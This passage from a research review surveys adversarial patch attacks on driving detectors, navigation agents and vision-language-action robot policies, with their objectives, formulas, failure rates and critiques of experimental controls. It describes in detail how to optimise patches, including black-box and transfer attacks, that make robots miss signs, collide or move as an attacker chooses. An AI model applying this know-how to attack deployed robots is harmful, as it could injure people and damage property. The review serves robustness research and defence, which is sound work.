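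Wang, Luo and colleagues then designed patches for the whole system, an approach they call SysAdv. Attackers usually optimise a patch equally for all apparent sizes of the sign. But a car moving at constant speed takes far more images in which the sign is small, and the frequency of each size is inversely proportional to the square of that size. SysAdv optimises the patch for this distribution. It also concentrates on the critical range, which runs from the braking distance to the farthest point at which the detector can detect the sign, because a detection closer than the braking distance comes too late for the car to stop in time.

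| Patch | Signs hidden, all distances | Signs hidden, critical range | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2, original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% at 25 mph |
| RP2 on YOLOv2, SysAdv | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE on YOLOv3, original | 53.3% | 33.8% | 0% at 25 and 30 mph |
| FTE on YOLOv3, SysAdv | 70.4% | 65.6% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE on YOLOv5, original | 41.0% | 26.6% | 0% at 25, 30 and 35 mph |
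| FTE on YOLOv5, SysAdv | 62.3% | 57.4% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The original RP2 patch hid the sign more often overall than the new FTE patch for YOLOv5, yet it caused no violations. The success rate in the critical range is a better guide to violations than the overall rate, though still a rough one. The new FTE patch failed at 25 mph because it hid the sign in only about 4% of images between 10 and 15 metres. The 10% in the table comes from a further modified version.

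Each rate at a given speed comes from ten runs, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in four. Deleting detections at random also makes misses independent within each distance range. If real misses occur in longer consecutive sequences, the original patches might have made the tracker drop the track more often than they did in the simulator.

A later test offers limited evidence of such runs. *AdROD* (2026), which mainly proposes a defence, put a SysAdv patch on a stop sign in the CARLA driving simulator and required three consecutive detections before the car reacted. Without the defence, the rates of missed and marginal stops depended mainly on the car's speed and little on the number of images processed per second. If misses were independent, processing more images should have helped noticeably.

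### Robots that fail to find an object

Indoor studies mostly use agents that search simulated homes. In the standard task, according to *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020), the agent succeeds if it issues a stop command within 0.1 metres of a valid viewpoint of the target. A failure therefore means the agent did not find the object, but does not show whether it hit anything. Some simulators let an agent slide along a wall after contact, whereas a real robot's bump sensor would stop it.

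Early work altered the scene or the whole image. *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (2020) changed the textures of surrounding objects. In one example, the agent failed to recognise a bed after the attack altered a sofa, a cabinet, a carpet and other furnishings. *Consistent Attack* (Ying, Qiaoben and colleagues, 2022) added one fixed perturbation to every image an agent received. The agent travels to given coordinates and has no separate detector. In one set of simulated buildings, its success rate fell from 83% to between 1% and 5%.

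A misled agent soon reaches places it would not otherwise visit, so Ying and colleagues also computed perturbations on images from the misled agent's own runs. For an agent with a depth camera, an ordinary universal perturbation reduced the success rate from 92% to 44%, while one that also accounted for whether each run reached its goal reduced it to 5%. They report no random-noise control.

Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, attacked a modular agent that uses the detector Mask R-CNN. They computed a partly transparent patch for the target object from 20 viewpoints around it and tested detection from 100 others. With the patch on a television, detection failed in 98% of the new views. It failed in 30% with a random patch and in 19% with no patch. They also compared their patch with an earlier attack that changes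 the object's whole texture:

| Target | Success, no attack | Success, altered texture | Success, patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Plant | 94% | 38% | 63% |
| Bed | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Chair | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Sofa | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Toilet | 81% | 75% | 56% |
| Average | 95% | 84% | 72% |

The altered texture hid the television in 85% of views, yet the agent found it every time. A search can succeed if the agent recognises the target just once from a good position. With the patch, detection failed in 98.35% of views. If each view failed independently at that rate, the chance of at least one detection would reach 60% after about 55 views. A robot that has to avoid a person has much less time and may need several detections in a row.

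The patch also lengthened the agent's route to the bed, even though the success rate did not change. Chen and colleagues describe 100 attempts per object, but figures such as 93.75% and 94.11% match 15 of 16 and 16 of 17, so the results are less precise than they look. They used the random patch only in the detection test, so it is unclear how much of the 22-point fall in navigation success comes from simply covering part of the object.

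An attacker may also want to choose where the robot goes. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, optimised the appearance of an object placed in the scene. Agents following written directions then stopped early or took a route of several steps that the attacker had chosen. The attack also worked with directions and paths that were not used to compute it, but it required full access to the agent's parameters.

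For driving planners that compute a path directly from images, *Off the Rails* (2026) reports a collision rate of 13.6% with one fixed patch and 38.4% when the attacker altered each image separately.

### False obstacles

A false obstacle can make a robot stop or take a detour, and if false obstacles block every route, the robot may stand still indefinitely. This error is often safer than failing to detect a person, but a sudden stop can cause a collision from behind, and a stationary robot can block a corridor.

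In *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), Chahe, Wang and colleagues tried to make a small robot car stop by showing it patterns on a screen carried by another car. The patterns were designed to make the target car's detector label a nearby traffic sign as a stop sign. They optimised the false box to coincide with the real sign, so that a laser scanner would confirm an object there. The changing patterns worked in 29 to 48% of images in surroundings like those used for training, but in only 4 to 5% in new ones. Chahe and colleagues did not report how often the target car stopped. At 5%, a tracker that needs three detections in a row would rarely react unless the errors came in consecutive images.

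*Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Szvoren, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens once a false obstacle is in the cost grid. Malicious software tried an obstacle at each point of the planned path, ran the A* planner each time and kept the position that produced the longest detour. Across 23 destinations in a simulated warehouse, the robot took 36% longer on average. A real four-legged Unitree Go1 lost about 10 seconds in a tunnel layout but almost no time at a simple turn, where the alternative route was nearly as short.

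A patch would probably do less damage than this software, because it has to keep the false obstacle in the right place as the robot approaches, and a laser scanner may clear the obstacle's cells. Szvoren and colleagues deliberately kept at least one route open, so they did not test whether the robot would freeze.

An attacker can instead exploit the planner by placing real obstacles. Szvoren and colleagues describe work by Wu and colleagues in which small changes to the surroundings prevented the planner from finding any path, with failure rates of up to 95%. In a second attack, the planned path avoided everything the robot had sensed but led into an obstacle hidden in a blind spot, and collision rates reached 90%. Comparing camera and laser data can expose a false obstacle, but not a real one placed to defeat the planner, because both sensors are correct.

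### Does success on single images overstate the danger?

Wang, Luo and colleagues' stop-sign result is the best evidence that success rates against a detector overstate the effect on a car's driving, since patches with success rates of up to 71% caused no violations. Cao and colleagues object to counting badly placed bounding boxes as successes, which supports this view, but they did not connect a detector to a car's brakes.

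In other tests by Wang, Luo and colleagues, however, an earlier adversarial T-shirt, designed without regard to tracking or braking, caused collisions in 47% of simulated runs, and a SysAdv version caused them in 82%. At 25 mph, the original shirt caused collisions in 20% of runs with YOLOv2 and none with YOLOv3 or YOLOv5. At 35 mph, the rates were 100% with YOLOv2, 80% with YOLOv3 and 60% with YOLOv5. They report no collision rate for a person without the shirt, so part of the increase at the higher speed may reflect how late these models detect a distant pedestrian.

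The absence of stop-sign violations also depended on hard braking. At 35 mph, the original FTE patch caused no violations when the car braked at 6 m/s². When the car braked at 3.4 m/s², the patch caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracking thresholds and 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. Gentler braking lengthens the braking distance from about 20 to 36 metres, so the car has to detect the sign from farther away. The patch hid the sign in 12% of images taken between 20 and 25 metres, but in nearly all of those taken beyond 30 metres.

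A miss rate averaged over single images can overstate or understate the danger, depending on which images the misses occur in. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), which tests patches on pedestrians' T-shirts, therefore reports both the detector's output and whether the simulated car comes to a complete stop.

Slow indoor robots may be more exposed than the stop-sign results suggest. The robot in the first worked example has to notice a person before they are 1.2 metres away, so its critical range is the last few metres before that point. The stop-sign patches were weakest at close range, but the patterned outfits in *AdvReal* disrupted most detections at 2 to 4 metres in good light. But a slow robot takes many images as it approaches, about 19 between 4 and 1.2 metres at ten images a second, and a patch has to prevent a confirmed track throughout. None of these system studies drove such a robot towards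 a person wearing a patch. A detector test could provide much of the missing evidence by recording the longest unbroken run of misses at each distance. An engineer could then compare those runs with the robot's stopping distance.

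## Simulated robot tasks: what a patch does to policies that act on camera images

Researchers measure a patch's effect on a VLA model by running whole tasks in a simulator, with and without the patch in the camera images, and counting the rollouts that fail. They can't count detection errors because the model has no detector and no explicit internal labels such as "person" or "obstacle".

### A wrong movement instead of a wrong label

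OpenVLA chooses its movements by classification. At each step it outputs seven values for the robot arm: changes in position along three axes, changes in rotation about three axes, and whether the gripper is open or closed. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) explain in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* that the model divides the range of each position and rotation value into 256 equal bins and picks one, much as an image classifier picks a label. Picking a wrong bin is a misclassification, but neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007, so most near misses do no harm and an attacker has to push the choice many bins away. π0 outputs continuous values, so its errors are more or less inaccurate movements rather than misclassifications.

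The error begins when the patch shifts the image tokens, which the language model combines with the instruction. If the word "bowl" then attends to the tokens under the patch instead of those showing the bowl, the arm may move in the wrong direction. The next camera image then shows the arm where it should not be.

A patch that misdirects the arm does more harm when the robot can't correct its course. Suppose a cup stands 10 cm from the gripper, each step covers 1 cm, and the patch turns every movement 30 degrees to one side. If the policy re-aims at the cup before each step, the gripper reaches it along a curve of about 11.5 cm. But if the patch also distorts the cup's apparent position, and the arm keeps moving in the same wrong direction, the gripper is 5 cm to one side after ten steps and misses the cup. Because the patch stays in view, even the corrections rely on distorted tokens. A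 drifting arm can also reach positions absent from its training demonstrations, where the policy may be unreliable even without a patch.

### The LIBERO benchmark

Most of the tests use LIBERO, a 2023 benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. It has four suites of ten tasks each, named Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. According to *When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025), they cover spatial relations, identifying objects, reaching a stated goal, and multi-step procedures. In one Spatial task, for example, the robot has to pick up the black bowl between the plate and the ramekin, while in one Long task it has to put both the alphabet soup and the cream cheese in a basket.

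A rollout fails if the robot has not completed the task within a set number of steps. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), a different group from the 2024 one, give the limits in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* as 220 steps for Spatial, 280 for Object, 300 for Goal and 520 for Long. Developers had fine-tuned the tested policies on the same suites, so the tasks were familiar.

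In most of these tests, software pastes the patch over part of the camera image rather than placing it in the simulated room, so the patch does not shrink with distance or disappear behind the arm as a printed sheet would.

### The first attacks, from 2024

Wang and colleagues designed their 2024 attacks around the bins. A patch that only made the correct bin less likely might produce a neighbouring bin and an almost identical movement. They therefore computed the average value that OpenVLA's probabilities imply,

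average movement = Σ_b Pr(b) · value(b)

and used it to pursue three goals:

- The untargeted action discrepancy attack (UADA) pushes this average towards whichever end of the permitted range lies farther from the correct value. With a range from −1 to 1 and a correct value of 0.2, the patch pushes towards −1.
- The untargeted position-aware attack (UPA) uses only the three position values. It turns the arm's direction of travel away from the correct one and increases the distance between the two movements.
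- The targeted manipulation attack (TMA) trains the patch to produce bins that the attacker has chosen.

They also proposed measuring a movement's error as a share of the largest possible error. In the example above, that maximum is 1.2, so an output of −0.4, which is 0.6 away from the correct value, scores 50%.

In simulation, the attacks raised failure rates to as much as 100%. Xu and colleagues later reran UADA and UPA on OpenVLA and measured failure rates of 92 to 99.6% across the four suites. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had less success when they reran the attacks on the Spatial suite for *VLA-Hijack*. UPA caused only 55% of rollouts to fail, while UADA caused 100% to fail when it targeted movement along three axes and 39% when it targeted one. An attack's strength evidently depends a good deal on its settings, and perhaps on how long each group ran the optimisation.

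All three attacks need the parameters of the whole policy, and UADA depends on OpenVLA's bins. None of them applies to π0 without changes.

### An attack on the encoder alone

The Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA), which Xu and colleagues published in October 2025, ignores the movements and distorts only what the encoder passes on. Write p_i for an image token from the clean image, p′_i for the token at the same place in the patched image, and w_j for the vector of a word in the instruction. One objective compares clean tokens with patched ones:

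L_contrast = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp(cos(p_i, p′_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(p_i, p′_j)/τ) ]

N is the number of image tokens, cos is the cosine similarity between two vectors, and τ controls how sharply the formula distinguishes between similar tokens. For each clean token, the formula measures how clearly the patched token at the same place stands out as the best match. The loss is near zero if that token stands out perfectly, and ln 256, or about 5.5, if all 256 patched tokens match equally well. The attacker maximises the loss so that the patched tokens no longer resemble the clean ones they replace.

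The other objective compares image tokens with the M words of the instruction:

L_align = (1/(N·M)) Σ_i Σ_j | cos(p_i, w_j) − cos(p′_i, w_j) |

If a token's similarity to the word "bowl" falls from 0.3 to 0.1 or rises from 0.3 to 0.5, that pair contributes 0.2. The preprint swaps the headings of the two formulas, but the correct pairing is clear from the combined objective, which gives L_contrast a weight of 0.8 and L_align a weight of 0.2.

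The patch measured 50 by 50 pixels, or 5% of the image. Each suite had 500 rollouts, which Xu and colleagues repeated with three random seeds. The table gives failure rates:

| Policy | Patch | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | None | 14.1% | 12.0% | 26.9% | 48.1% |
| OpenVLA | Random | 34.8% | 39.2% | 37.9% | 74.9% |
| OpenVLA | EDPA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
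| OpenVLA-OFT | None | 1.4% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 4.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Random | 8.1% | 15.9% | 5.1% | 28.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | EDPA | 39.7% | 52.3% | 80.8% | 86.4% |
| π0 | None | 3.5% | 2.3% | 12.0% | 40.8% |
| π0 | Random | 4.0% | 4.3% | 17.5% | 51.9% |
| π0 | EDPA | 29.8% | 39.5% | 44.3% | 70.7% |

OpenVLA never completed a task with the EDPA patch in view. UADA and UPA had nearly the same effect, so this test cannot show which attack is stronger, but it does show that an attacker does not need the language model's parameters.

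The importance of each objective depends on the policy. Against OpenVLA, the patch worked with either objective alone or any mixture of the two. π0 failed more often as the weight on L_contrast increased, so displacing the tokens seems to harm π0 more than changing their similarity to the instruction. Lu and colleagues' tests on OpenVLA-OFT had also suggested that displaced features were the main cause of failure.

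### How much harm a random patch does

Optimisation doesn't explain all of OpenVLA's failures, because a random-noise patch also made it fail more often. Averaged over the suites, OpenVLA's failure rate was 25% with no patch, 47% with the random patch and 100% with EDPA. The random patch therefore accounts for more than a quarter of the total increase, and for slightly more than half on the Long suite.

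Little of the harm can come from the square hiding something the robot needs. After Xu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA's encoder to resist patches, the same random squares hid just as much of the picture but changed its failure rates by no more than 1.5 points in any suite. The original encoder must therefore have been sensitive to unfamiliar clutter.

The control also varies between studies. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, used an ordinary picture instead of noise. All three groups in the table below tested versions of OpenVLA fine-tuned for each suite:

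| Source | Unoptimised patch | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range across the three groups | None | 14–16% | 12–17% | 21–27% | 45–48% |
| Xu and colleagues | Random noise | 34.8% | 39.2% | 37.9% | 74.9% |
| Fu and colleagues | Random noise | 26.8% | 27.4% | 24.6% | 48.6% |
| Han and colleagues | Ordinary picture | 27.0% | 38.0% | 26.0% | 67.0% |

The groups report similar failure rates for OpenVLA without a patch, so the policies are comparable. The differences probably come from where each group placed the patch and what it contained. An attack that makes OpenVLA fail in 35% of Spatial rollouts, or 70% of Long ones, may have no more effect than clutter, and testing this requires a control from the same study.

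### Whether a second camera helps

OpenVLA uses one fixed camera, while the tested versions of OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also use a camera on the robot's wrist. Under EDPA, OpenVLA failed every rollout it would otherwise have completed, OpenVLA-OFT failed about two-thirds of such rollouts, and π0 failed just over a third. Xu and colleagues suggest that the extra view makes a policy more robust.

Their test cannot isolate the effect of the number of cameras, because OpenVLA-OFT also has a different action head from OpenVLA, and π0 differs in its encoder, language model and training data. A fair comparison would train two copies of one policy that differ only in the number of cameras.

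Xu and colleagues also computed a separate patch for each camera and pasted it into that camera's images, because they could not match the wrist camera's view to the fixed camera's as the arm moved. As a result, the two patches did not behave like a single object. A real sheet of paper on the table would often leave the wrist camera's view, which should make the attack weaker. However, the researchers point out that they could not optimise a patch for both views together, and an attacker who managed this might do better.

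### Attention maps and the look of the robot arm

To find out how the EDPA patch misleads OpenVLA, Xu and colleagues fixed it in the top left corner of the image and mapped the attention from words in the instruction to parts of the image. On clean images, most of the attention went to the arm and the relevant objects. A random patch barely changed this. With the EDPA patch, attention shifted largely to the patch in both the first and last layers of the language model.

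EDPA has no objective that rewards attention, so the shift seems to be a by-product of displacing the tokens. The maps cover only a few sample words and do not establish that the shift causes the failures. Random patches left attention mostly in place and still made OpenVLA fail more often, so at least some failures probably have another cause.

The patches computed with EDPA, UADA and UPA all contain shapes that resemble a robot arm, most clearly in the EDPA patches for OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT. Xu and colleagues propose that the encoders have overfitted to the appearance of robot arms. Robot datasets are small compared with collections of web images, and a fixed camera records the arm in nearly every frame. They add that π0, whose training included wrist-camera images from the start, resists the patches best. This is consistent with their hypothesis, but many other differences between the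 policies would explain it equally well.

Fu and colleagues tested part of the idea in May 2026 by pasting in a plain, unoptimised picture of a robot arm. OpenVLA failed in 66% of rollouts on the Spatial suite with the picture, against 27% with random noise and 16% with no patch. Its average failure rates across all four suites were 50% with the picture, 32% with noise and 26% with no patch. The picture had much less effect on two other policies. UniVLA's average failure rate was 10% with the picture and 7% with noise, and CronusVLA's was 10% with either.

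Fu and colleagues instead argue that a policy has to find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement, and that a second arm gives it a false starting point. If so, the weakness comes from how the policy works, and more varied training images might not remove it. In a further experiment on UniVLA, patches designed to imitate an arm did little unless they also weakened the features of the real arm.

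Several tests could separate these explanations:

- Researchers could compare the picture of the arm with a picture of another familiar object, such as a hammer, since any recognisable object may distract more than noise does.
- They could compute EDPA patches against the public SigLIP and DINOv2 encoders, before any robot training. If arm-like shapes still appear, overfitting to robot data cannot be the cause.
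- They could retrain one policy on images in which the arm's appearance varies widely. The overfitting hypothesis predicts that the picture would then lose most of its effect.
- They could give a policy the exact angles of its joints as an extra input. If Fu and colleagues are right, a policy that relied on those readings would be harder to mislead with a second arm.

### Attacks computed from the start of a task

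An attacker who computes a patch from recordings of complete rollouts knows in advance everything the camera will show. In a June 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, the attacker sees only the first 10 to 40 frames. A program computes one patch from these frames and adds it to all the later ones.

The method first finds the square of 3 by 3 image tokens with the most weight in the attention map of the last observed frame, which gives a patch of 42 by 42 pixels. It then optimises the patch to move the attention of nouns such as "bowl" away from the objects they name, and to turn the policy's movements in a direction that bends the arm's path. To choose this direction, it extends the path observed so far in 100 possible directions, fits a smooth curve through each version and selects the direction with the sharpest bend. In the first frame with the patch, most movements deviated by 30 to 60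 degrees.

OpenVLA's failure rates rose with the number of observed frames, up to about 30:

| Frames observed | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.4% | 83.2% | 47.0% | 71.0% |
| 20 | 70.4% | 86.4% | 60.2% | 73.8% |
| 30 | 73.8% | 90.7% | 72.8% | 86.6% |
| 40 | 72.4% | 89.7% | 71.7% | 89.1% |

On Hume, a policy with a different architecture, patches made from 30 frames caused failure rates of 82 to 86%. On OpenVLA, the attention objective and the path objective both contributed to the failure rate. On the Long suite with 30 frames, removing the attention objective lowered the rate from 86.6% to 58.5%, while removing the path objective lowered it to 73.0%.

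UADA, UPA and TMA did worse under the same conditions, at 44 to 64% with 30 frames. But the researchers allowed every attack only 50 rounds of optimisation, which may suit their own method better than the older ones.

The simulated tests have no random-patch control, which matters because the method places the patch where attention is highest. That is often on or beside the object the robot needs, so the patch may succeed partly by hiding that object. After 10 frames, the Spatial result is no higher than Xu and colleagues' result for random noise. The study also gives no failure rate without a patch for the simulated tests. With UADA computed from 10 frames, OpenVLA failed in only 12% of Long rollouts, although three other groups measured failure rates of 45 to 48% with no patch. The rollouts the study counted may therefore differ from theirs.

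Time would be another obstacle for a real attacker. Computing the patch took about 50 seconds on an NVIDIA H100, one of the fastest processors for such work. At ten steps a second, a Spatial task reaches its step limit after 22 seconds and a Long task after 52. The simulated robot waits while the patch is computed, but in a real room the patch would be ready only for the robot's next attempt. The attacker also needs the policy's attention maps and gradients, so the attack is not black-box.

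### Natural-looking patches and chosen movements

The patches so far look like coloured noise or fragments of machinery, which a person in the room might notice. In August 2026, Han and colleagues presented DURA, a method that produces patches resembling ordinary pictures. It uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in small steps. DURA adds some noise to a normal picture, then removes it over 200 steps. After each step, it nudges the picture towards one that makes the robot perform a movement the attacker has chosen. It also keeps pulling the picture back towards the original so that it still looks natural.

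With full access to the policy, DURA made OpenVLA and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs discrete movements, fail in every rollout. In a black-box version, the attacker submits images and instructions to the policy and receives only the resulting movements. This version made OpenVLA fail in 86% of rollouts, compared with 40% for the ordinary picture and 24% for no patch. It made π0-FAST fail in every rollout, compared with 21% for the ordinary picture and 15% for no patch. Each black-box patch took about 205,000 queries, which is practical for an attacker who owns a copy of the policy but hardly for one who must use somebody else's robot. TMA, adapted to work through queries, made OpenVLA fail in 42% of rollouts, barely more than the ordinary picture did.

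Han and colleagues also counted the steps at which OpenVLA's movement matched the one the attacker chose, such as staying still or moving forward, because a failed task does not show that the robot did what the attacker wanted. The movements matched at 82% of steps with full access and 67% in the black-box version, compared with 25% without a patch. An attacker can evidently impose a simple movement for most of a rollout. Steering an arm through a sequence of different movements would be harder, because the same printed picture would have to produce a different output at each stage. The study does not report the share of matching steps for the ordinary picture, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from clutter making the arm hesitate.

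On the Spatial suite, the white-box patch had only a modest effect when it covered 1% of the image or less, but it caused 77% of rollouts to fail at 2% coverage and 99% at 5%. Xu and colleagues also found that failure rates rose with patch size for all three of their policies.

### Patches compared with noise

Yan and colleagues tested both patches and full-image noise in VLA-Fool, a November 2025 set of attacks on OpenVLA. They optimised one patch to look like a small object in the scene and another to sit on the robot's arm. The noise was random, unlike a universal perturbation, but it shows how OpenVLA performs when the whole image changes.

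| Alteration | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch as an object | 64.0% | 66.8% | 77.8% | 94.6% |
| Patch on the arm | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 21.4% | 86.7% | 19.1% | 66.7% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 76.2% | 96.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Speckle noise | 33.3% | 87.0% | 45.2% | 50.0% |

The patch on the arm caused every rollout to fail, as expected if the policy depends on finding its arm. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did much more harm than Gaussian noise, which changes all pixels slightly. Three other kinds of noise caused average failure rates of 50 to 54%.

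These figures are rough. OpenVLA had five attempts at each task, and many of the percentages for noise are consistent with totals of only 24, 30 or 42 rollouts, so chance can shift them by 15 points or more. The average for speckle noise is 83.3% in the text but 53.8% in the results table. Most importantly, Yan and colleagues don't report how often OpenVLA failed without an alteration, and they stopped each rollout after 200 steps. LIBERO's usual limit for Long tasks is 520 steps, so some rollouts of those tasks may have failed for lack of time.

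### A textured ball in a two-armed task

LIBERO tests with pasted patches do not show whether an object placed in the scene would have the same effect. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a different simulator, RoboTwin, and placed a ball with a 3 cm radius and an optimised surface in the scene. The ball's apparent size and angle change with the camera view, as a real object's would. The attack was tested on the policies π0 and RDT, which controlled two arms in 13 tasks.

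The attack uses only the policy's outputs. A program changes every colour value on the ball at random by a small amount, runs the task, reverses the changes and runs it again. The difference in score between the two runs indicates which way to adjust the surface. The score is higher for failed tasks, abrupt changes of direction and departures from the normal path, with more weight on departures late in the task, when the gripper has to be precise. The optimisation took about a week on one processor.

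Yang and colleagues report that the ball reduced average success by 31.2 to 39.9%. In a harder mode with random lighting and irrelevant objects, success fell to about 2% for both policies. How serious this is depends on how often the policies succeed in the same mode without the ball, and a plain ball of the same size is the natural control. The ball still had a considerable effect when it appeared in only one camera's view, which is another reason to be cautious about relying on a second camera.

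### Failed tasks and injuries

A failure rate counts every failure equally, whether the robot freezes above the table, drops a can of soup or swings into a shelf. The movements Han and colleagues chose included staying still, so some of their failures may have been among the safest things an arm could do. Failure rates can also miss disruption in rollouts that succeed. In the 2026 tests by Wang and colleagues, 26% of Spatial rollouts still succeeded with a patch computed from 30 frames, but their measure of delay implies that the successful rollouts used up about half of their spare time on average.

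Measures of movement error come closer to measuring danger. In 2024, Wang and colleagues chose to maximise these errors because large, fast motions are more likely to hurt someone. Even so, a large error in a harmless direction scores higher than a small one towards a hand. The tabletop scenes in these benchmarks generally contain no people, so they don't test whether a patch would make a policy hit someone, or whether the policy would avoid a person when no patch is in view.

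A closer test would put a simulated hand beside the bowl and compare runs with no patch, a random patch and an optimised patch, recording the arm's speed, its distance from the hand and the force of any contact. The arm's controller should also enforce its usual limits on speed and force, because those limits can alter a policy's distorted command before it reaches the motors.

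## Transfer tests: one patch on other policies, tasks and training recipes

In most of the simulated tests so far, attackers computed a patch on the same policy they then attacked. When a company keeps its policy private, attackers have to compute the patch on a public surrogate instead. The victim policy may be a retrained copy of the surrogate, share only its vision encoder, or have little in common with it. It may also perform tasks that the attackers did not use to compute the patch.

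### A patch designed to transfer

Lu and colleagues designed their attack, UPA-RFAS, for this situation. It takes OpenVLA as the surrogate and optimises a patch of 50 by 50 pixels to maximise a weighted sum of four objectives:

J = L_1 + 10·L_con + L_att + 0.5·L_sem

L_1 adds up the absolute changes in the image features after the projector. L_con compares a clean image's similarity to its own patched version, s_own, with its similarity to the patched version of a different image, s_other. Lu and colleagues processed two images at a time, so for each image the objective reduces to

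L_con = ln(1 + exp((s_other − s_own)/0.07))

When s_other is 0.5, L_con is almost zero if s_own is 0.9 and about 1.6 if s_own is 0.4. The patch therefore raises L_con most by making an image look less like its own original than a different scene does.

L_att applies to the 30% of instruction tokens that attend most to the image. It rewards any increase in the share of their attention on the tokens under the patch, and requires this increase to exceed the largest increase elsewhere by at least 0.1. It also penalises extra attention to the rest of the image, but the shares add up to 1, so this penalty is zero whenever the patch gains attention. L_sem pulls the average feature under the patch towards phrases such as "pick up" and "left", and pushes it away from the instruction as a whole.

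The optimisation alternates between two phases. In the inner phase, a program adds faint noise to each image, changing colour values by at most 2 on a 0–255 scale, and adjusts the noise over 8 steps to undo the patch's effect on the features. In the outer phase, it keeps this noise fixed and adjusts the patch over 50 steps to restore the effect. Earlier work on image classifiers had found that attacks transfer better from surrogates trained to resist attacks. Training a VLA model this way would take a great deal of computation, so Lu and colleagues used the noise as a substitute.

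They tested the patch on OpenVLA-OFT and π0 in the LIBERO simulator, with two versions of the surrogate. Developers had fine-tuned one on LIBERO's Long suite and trained the other on BridgeData V2, a collection of about 60,000 recordings of real robot arms. The table gives success rates, with the most harmful of six earlier attacks for comparison:

| Victim | No patch | Earlier attack, LIBERO surrogate | UPA-RFAS, LIBERO surrogate | Earlier attack, real-robot surrogate | UPA-RFAS, real-robot surrogate |
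|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 98.25% | 41.25% | 5.75% | 65.0% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 97.0% | 60.75% | 43.5% | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 88.5% | 86.0% | 89.0% | 83.5% |

Lu and colleagues use "physical" in the last two columns to describe only the surrogate's training data. All the rollouts in the table were simulated, which is why the success rates without a patch are the same for both surrogates. Lu and colleagues suggest that a real robot's smoother trajectories and mechanical redundancy partly explain the weaker results in these columns, but these tests didn't use a real robot. A simpler explanation is that the recordings of real robots look less like LIBERO.

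With the LIBERO surrogate, UPA-RFAS reduced the success rate of the separately tuned OpenVLA-OFT on the Long suite from 94% to 3%. Four of the six earlier attacks did about as well on that suite, perhaps because the surrogate had been trained on the same tasks. Much of UPA-RFAS's advantage came from the Object suite, where it left a success rate of 43%, compared with 86 to 95% for the earlier attacks.

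### How much of a difference is noise

Each average in the table comes from 400 rollouts, 100 per suite, so chance alone can change it by several points. The standard error of the difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂, each from n rollouts, is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

With both rates near 62% and 400 rollouts per patch, the standard error of the difference is 3.4 points. Two equally strong patches would therefore differ by up to about 7 points in 95% of comparisons. For a single suite of 100 rollouts per patch, the margin is about 13 points.

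The formula helps interpret tests in which Lu and colleagues removed parts of their attack, using the separately tuned OpenVLA-OFT and the real-robot surrogate. Removing L_con weakened the attack by 2.8 standard errors, and removing both feature objectives, L_1 and L_con, weakened it by about 8. The other removals made no difference beyond chance. The success rate was 61.5% with the complete attack, 62.25% without the two-phase procedure and 63.5% without L_sem, and removing L_att or L_1 alone had similarly small effects. There is therefore no good evidence that the attention objective, the semantic objective or the two-phase procedure improves transfer.

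The transfer tests have no random-patch control. In Xu and colleagues' tests, random patches left OpenVLA-OFT with an average success rate of about 86%, almost the same as UPA-RFAS without its feature objectives. The earlier attacks computed on the real-robot surrogate left success rates of 84.5 to 90.25%, so they may not have transferred at all. Xu and colleagues also found that random patches lowered π0's success rate by about 5 points, compared with 6 and 8.5 points for UPA-RFAS. These comparisons are rough because the groups placed their patches differently, but they suggest that clutter could explain most of the drop on π0.

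The success rate was 71.25% when the phrases in L_sem were only verbs and 75.0% when they were only directions. Both are higher than the 63.5% without L_sem, so a poorly chosen semantic objective seems to be worse than having none.

Another possible reason is that separate optimisation runs produce patches of different strength, which the formula does not account for. In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) computed three patches against π0.5 with UADA, one of the 2024 attacks. On the Spatial suite, these patches made π0.5 fail an average of 34.7% of the tasks it would otherwise complete, with a standard deviation of 46.2 points. This is consistent with one patch causing failure on nearly every task and the other two on almost none. A comparison based on one patch per method could easily rank the methods wrongly.

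### Imitating the robot's arm

Fu and colleagues based VLA-Hijack on their theory that a policy must find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement. The attack makes the features of the patched image less similar to those of the clean image, with up to three times as much weight on the regions that receive the most attention in the encoder, which usually include the arm. It also makes the tokens under the patch resemble an arm. For five steps the target is a set of words such as "robot" and "claw", and for the next five it is the average feature of the real arm, which the segmentation model SAM 3 cuts out of clean images.

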